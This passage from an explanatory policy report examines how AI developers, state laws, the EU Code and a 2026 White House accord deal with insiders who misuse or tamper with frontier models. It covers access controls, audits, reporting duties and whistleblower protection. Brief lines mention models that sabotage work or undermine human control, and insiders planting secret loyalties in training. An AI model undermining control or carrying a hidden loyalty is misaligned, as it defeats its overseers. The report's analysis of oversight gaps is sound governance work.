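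OpenAI also divided information more strictly. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that under a system called "tenting", only people admitted to a project could see its code and data. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reported that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*. OpenAI has since refined the approach.

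Misuse may be harder to hide in a tent of this kind than in many small compartments, because the people in the tent can compare everything they see. But the project's lead may have authority over all of them, so the company would need to admit at least one reviewer who does not answer to that lead.

In July 2026, OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and gave the work to senior staff in other teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* concludes that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI still slowed its next model in August because of the model's cyber abilities, but that danger fell within one person's area, whereas signs of insider misuse might be spread across several.

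Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI has also dismissed members of its insider risk team, which guards against leaks of secrets such as model weights. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. That committee is therefore the main internal check on an executive who wants to overrule the safety group.

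### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The research group METR compared the safety policies of 12 AI companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the policies, including Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's, covered keeping unauthorised people away from model weights. METR sorted the policies' contents into nine common elements, such as testing for dangerous abilities and conditions for halting development. None of the nine is specifically about staff who tamper with training, though individual policies may mention such tampering.

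Delaney and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's policy suggests safeguards for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Some of these safeguards could also catch a person working through an AI agent, but they are designed for a model acting on its own. After the Grok incident of May 2025, xAI made its clearest promise about tampering, which covered the chatbot's written instructions but not its training.

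### What the laws demand

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, closely resembles New York's RAISE Act. In the European Union, companies can sign a Code of Practice to show they comply with the AI Act. Delaney and colleagues explain how the two state laws and the Code deal with models that companies use internally.

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
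| Internal use | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; report on them every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" | Assess severe risks, and tell the EU's AI Office how the company uses a model to develop or test others |
| Insiders | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying, including by its own staff | Protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models |
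| Serious incidents | California: report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York: 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Minimum standard for the company's plan | None | The company must justify why it considers the remaining risk acceptable |

The state laws mainly require companies to make promises and keep them. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own plan, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with SB 53, and says there that granting access to unreleased models "may be monitored and logged". Because of the word "may", a company could follow this wording without ever logging who was granted access.

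The EU Code is more explicit about insiders, but it binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the AI Act in another way. Delaney and colleagues write that the Act is unclear about whether it covers internal use.

These laws also set a high threshold for harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model that slightly favours one company's products would fall far below this threshold. A secret loyalty might exceed it, but somebody would have to discover the loyalty first.

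Under SB 53, an unauthorised change to a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that caught an insider steering a model before release would therefore usually have no duty to tell the state, and other companies might never learn how it happened. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised" covers a change that a chief executive secretly orders, because the company may later say that the chief executive had the authority to order it.

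Illinois may go further. CPO Magazine reports that the state has passed a bill requiring AI developers to have their security safeguards audited by an outsider every year and to report critical safety failures within 72 hours. The audit would at least let an outsider check whether staff follow the company's plan.

### What a report on insiders could contain

The laws leave companies to decide what to report, so Delaney and colleagues propose a common list. They sort the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity.

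| | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Means | How much more its internal models help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks than public ones do, and whether they refuse clearly harmful instructions from staff |
| Motive | Background checks for high-risk roles, breaches of security rules (malicious or not), how many people it flagged and how it responded |
| Opportunity | How many people have each kind of access, including to models with few safety limits; what it logs; which actions need several approvals; security tests and past breaches |

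In some of the security tests, testers would play insiders helped by a foreign intelligence service. The company would also have to present the strongest arguments against its conclusion that the risk is acceptable. If something seriously undermined that conclusion, the company would have to send the regulator a full update within 14 days.

Delaney and colleagues want companies to send regulators the evidence about insiders in a confidential annex, separate from the evidence about misbehaving AI. A malicious employee who read how the company vets staff or monitors access could use that knowledge to avoid detection. For the same reason, companies seldom publish the results of security tests.

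Secrecy gives less protection against senior insiders, who may already know the secret details or have written the annex themselves. It also prevents outside researchers from comparing companies. A company could probably publish some figures safely, such as roughly how many people have access to the weights, while keeping its monitoring methods secret.

The list describes controls better than it shows whether they work. It covers which actions need several approvals, but not how often the second approver refuses or whether that person works for the requester. The NSA adopted a two-person rule and still had gaps years later. Delaney and colleagues concede that the reports are useful only if regulators can assess them properly. A regulator could start by asking for every case in the past three months in which someone bypassed a control, and the name of whoever allowed it.

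### Reporting a single fragment

Tips exposed more of the frauds in ACFE's sample than any other method, so it matters how the law treats people who speak up. SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken SB 53.

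Someone who has seen only one odd thing will rarely meet this test. In the earlier calculation, a single sign raised the probability of misuse to 0.3%. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would probably qualify, but an engineer who noticed that a computing job had run too long probably would not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but they too need reasonable cause to believe someone has broken the law.

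Precise promises help employees who have only a fragment of the evidence, provided that the law protects them, because a broken rule is much easier to report than a suspicion. Suppose a company's published plan requires two people to approve every change to the training data, and an employee finds a change with only one approval. The employee doesn't need to know who benefited or what the other teams saw, because the missing approval may itself violate the plan, and therefore SB 53.

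SB 53 also requires large developers to give the same employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, which they need only a good-faith belief to use. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and brief its officers and directors quarterly, leaving out any whom the report accuses. That exception would help most when the accused is an executive, who might otherwise learn of the report in time to interfere.

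Anthropic staff can also ask informally about possible breaches of the company's safety policy, under a reporting and anti-retaliation policy that it updated in 2026. This suits someone who has noticed one odd thing, because they do not have to accuse anybody. It would help more if the person who answered recorded each question and compared it with other people's.

European law is somewhat broader. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the directive covers "reasonable suspicions" as well as proof. But the suspected breach must have already happened or be very likely to happen, and one unexplained file is unlikely to show either.

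### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on internal controls and independent audits. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

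The White House later set dates. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the companies had also set a January date for reviews by their boards.

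The largest gap in the state laws is that they let each company write its own standard. A minimum standard would fill that gap. To address insider misuse, it would need to cover changes to training data and scoring code as well as access to weights, and let auditors compare what a company planned to train with what it trained.

The companies have agreed to hire auditors before the standards are due, so the first auditors may begin work without knowing what to check. The auditors will also depend on the companies for their fees. A chief executive who disliked an auditor's questions might be able to replace the auditor, unless the board or someone else outside the executive's control made that decision.
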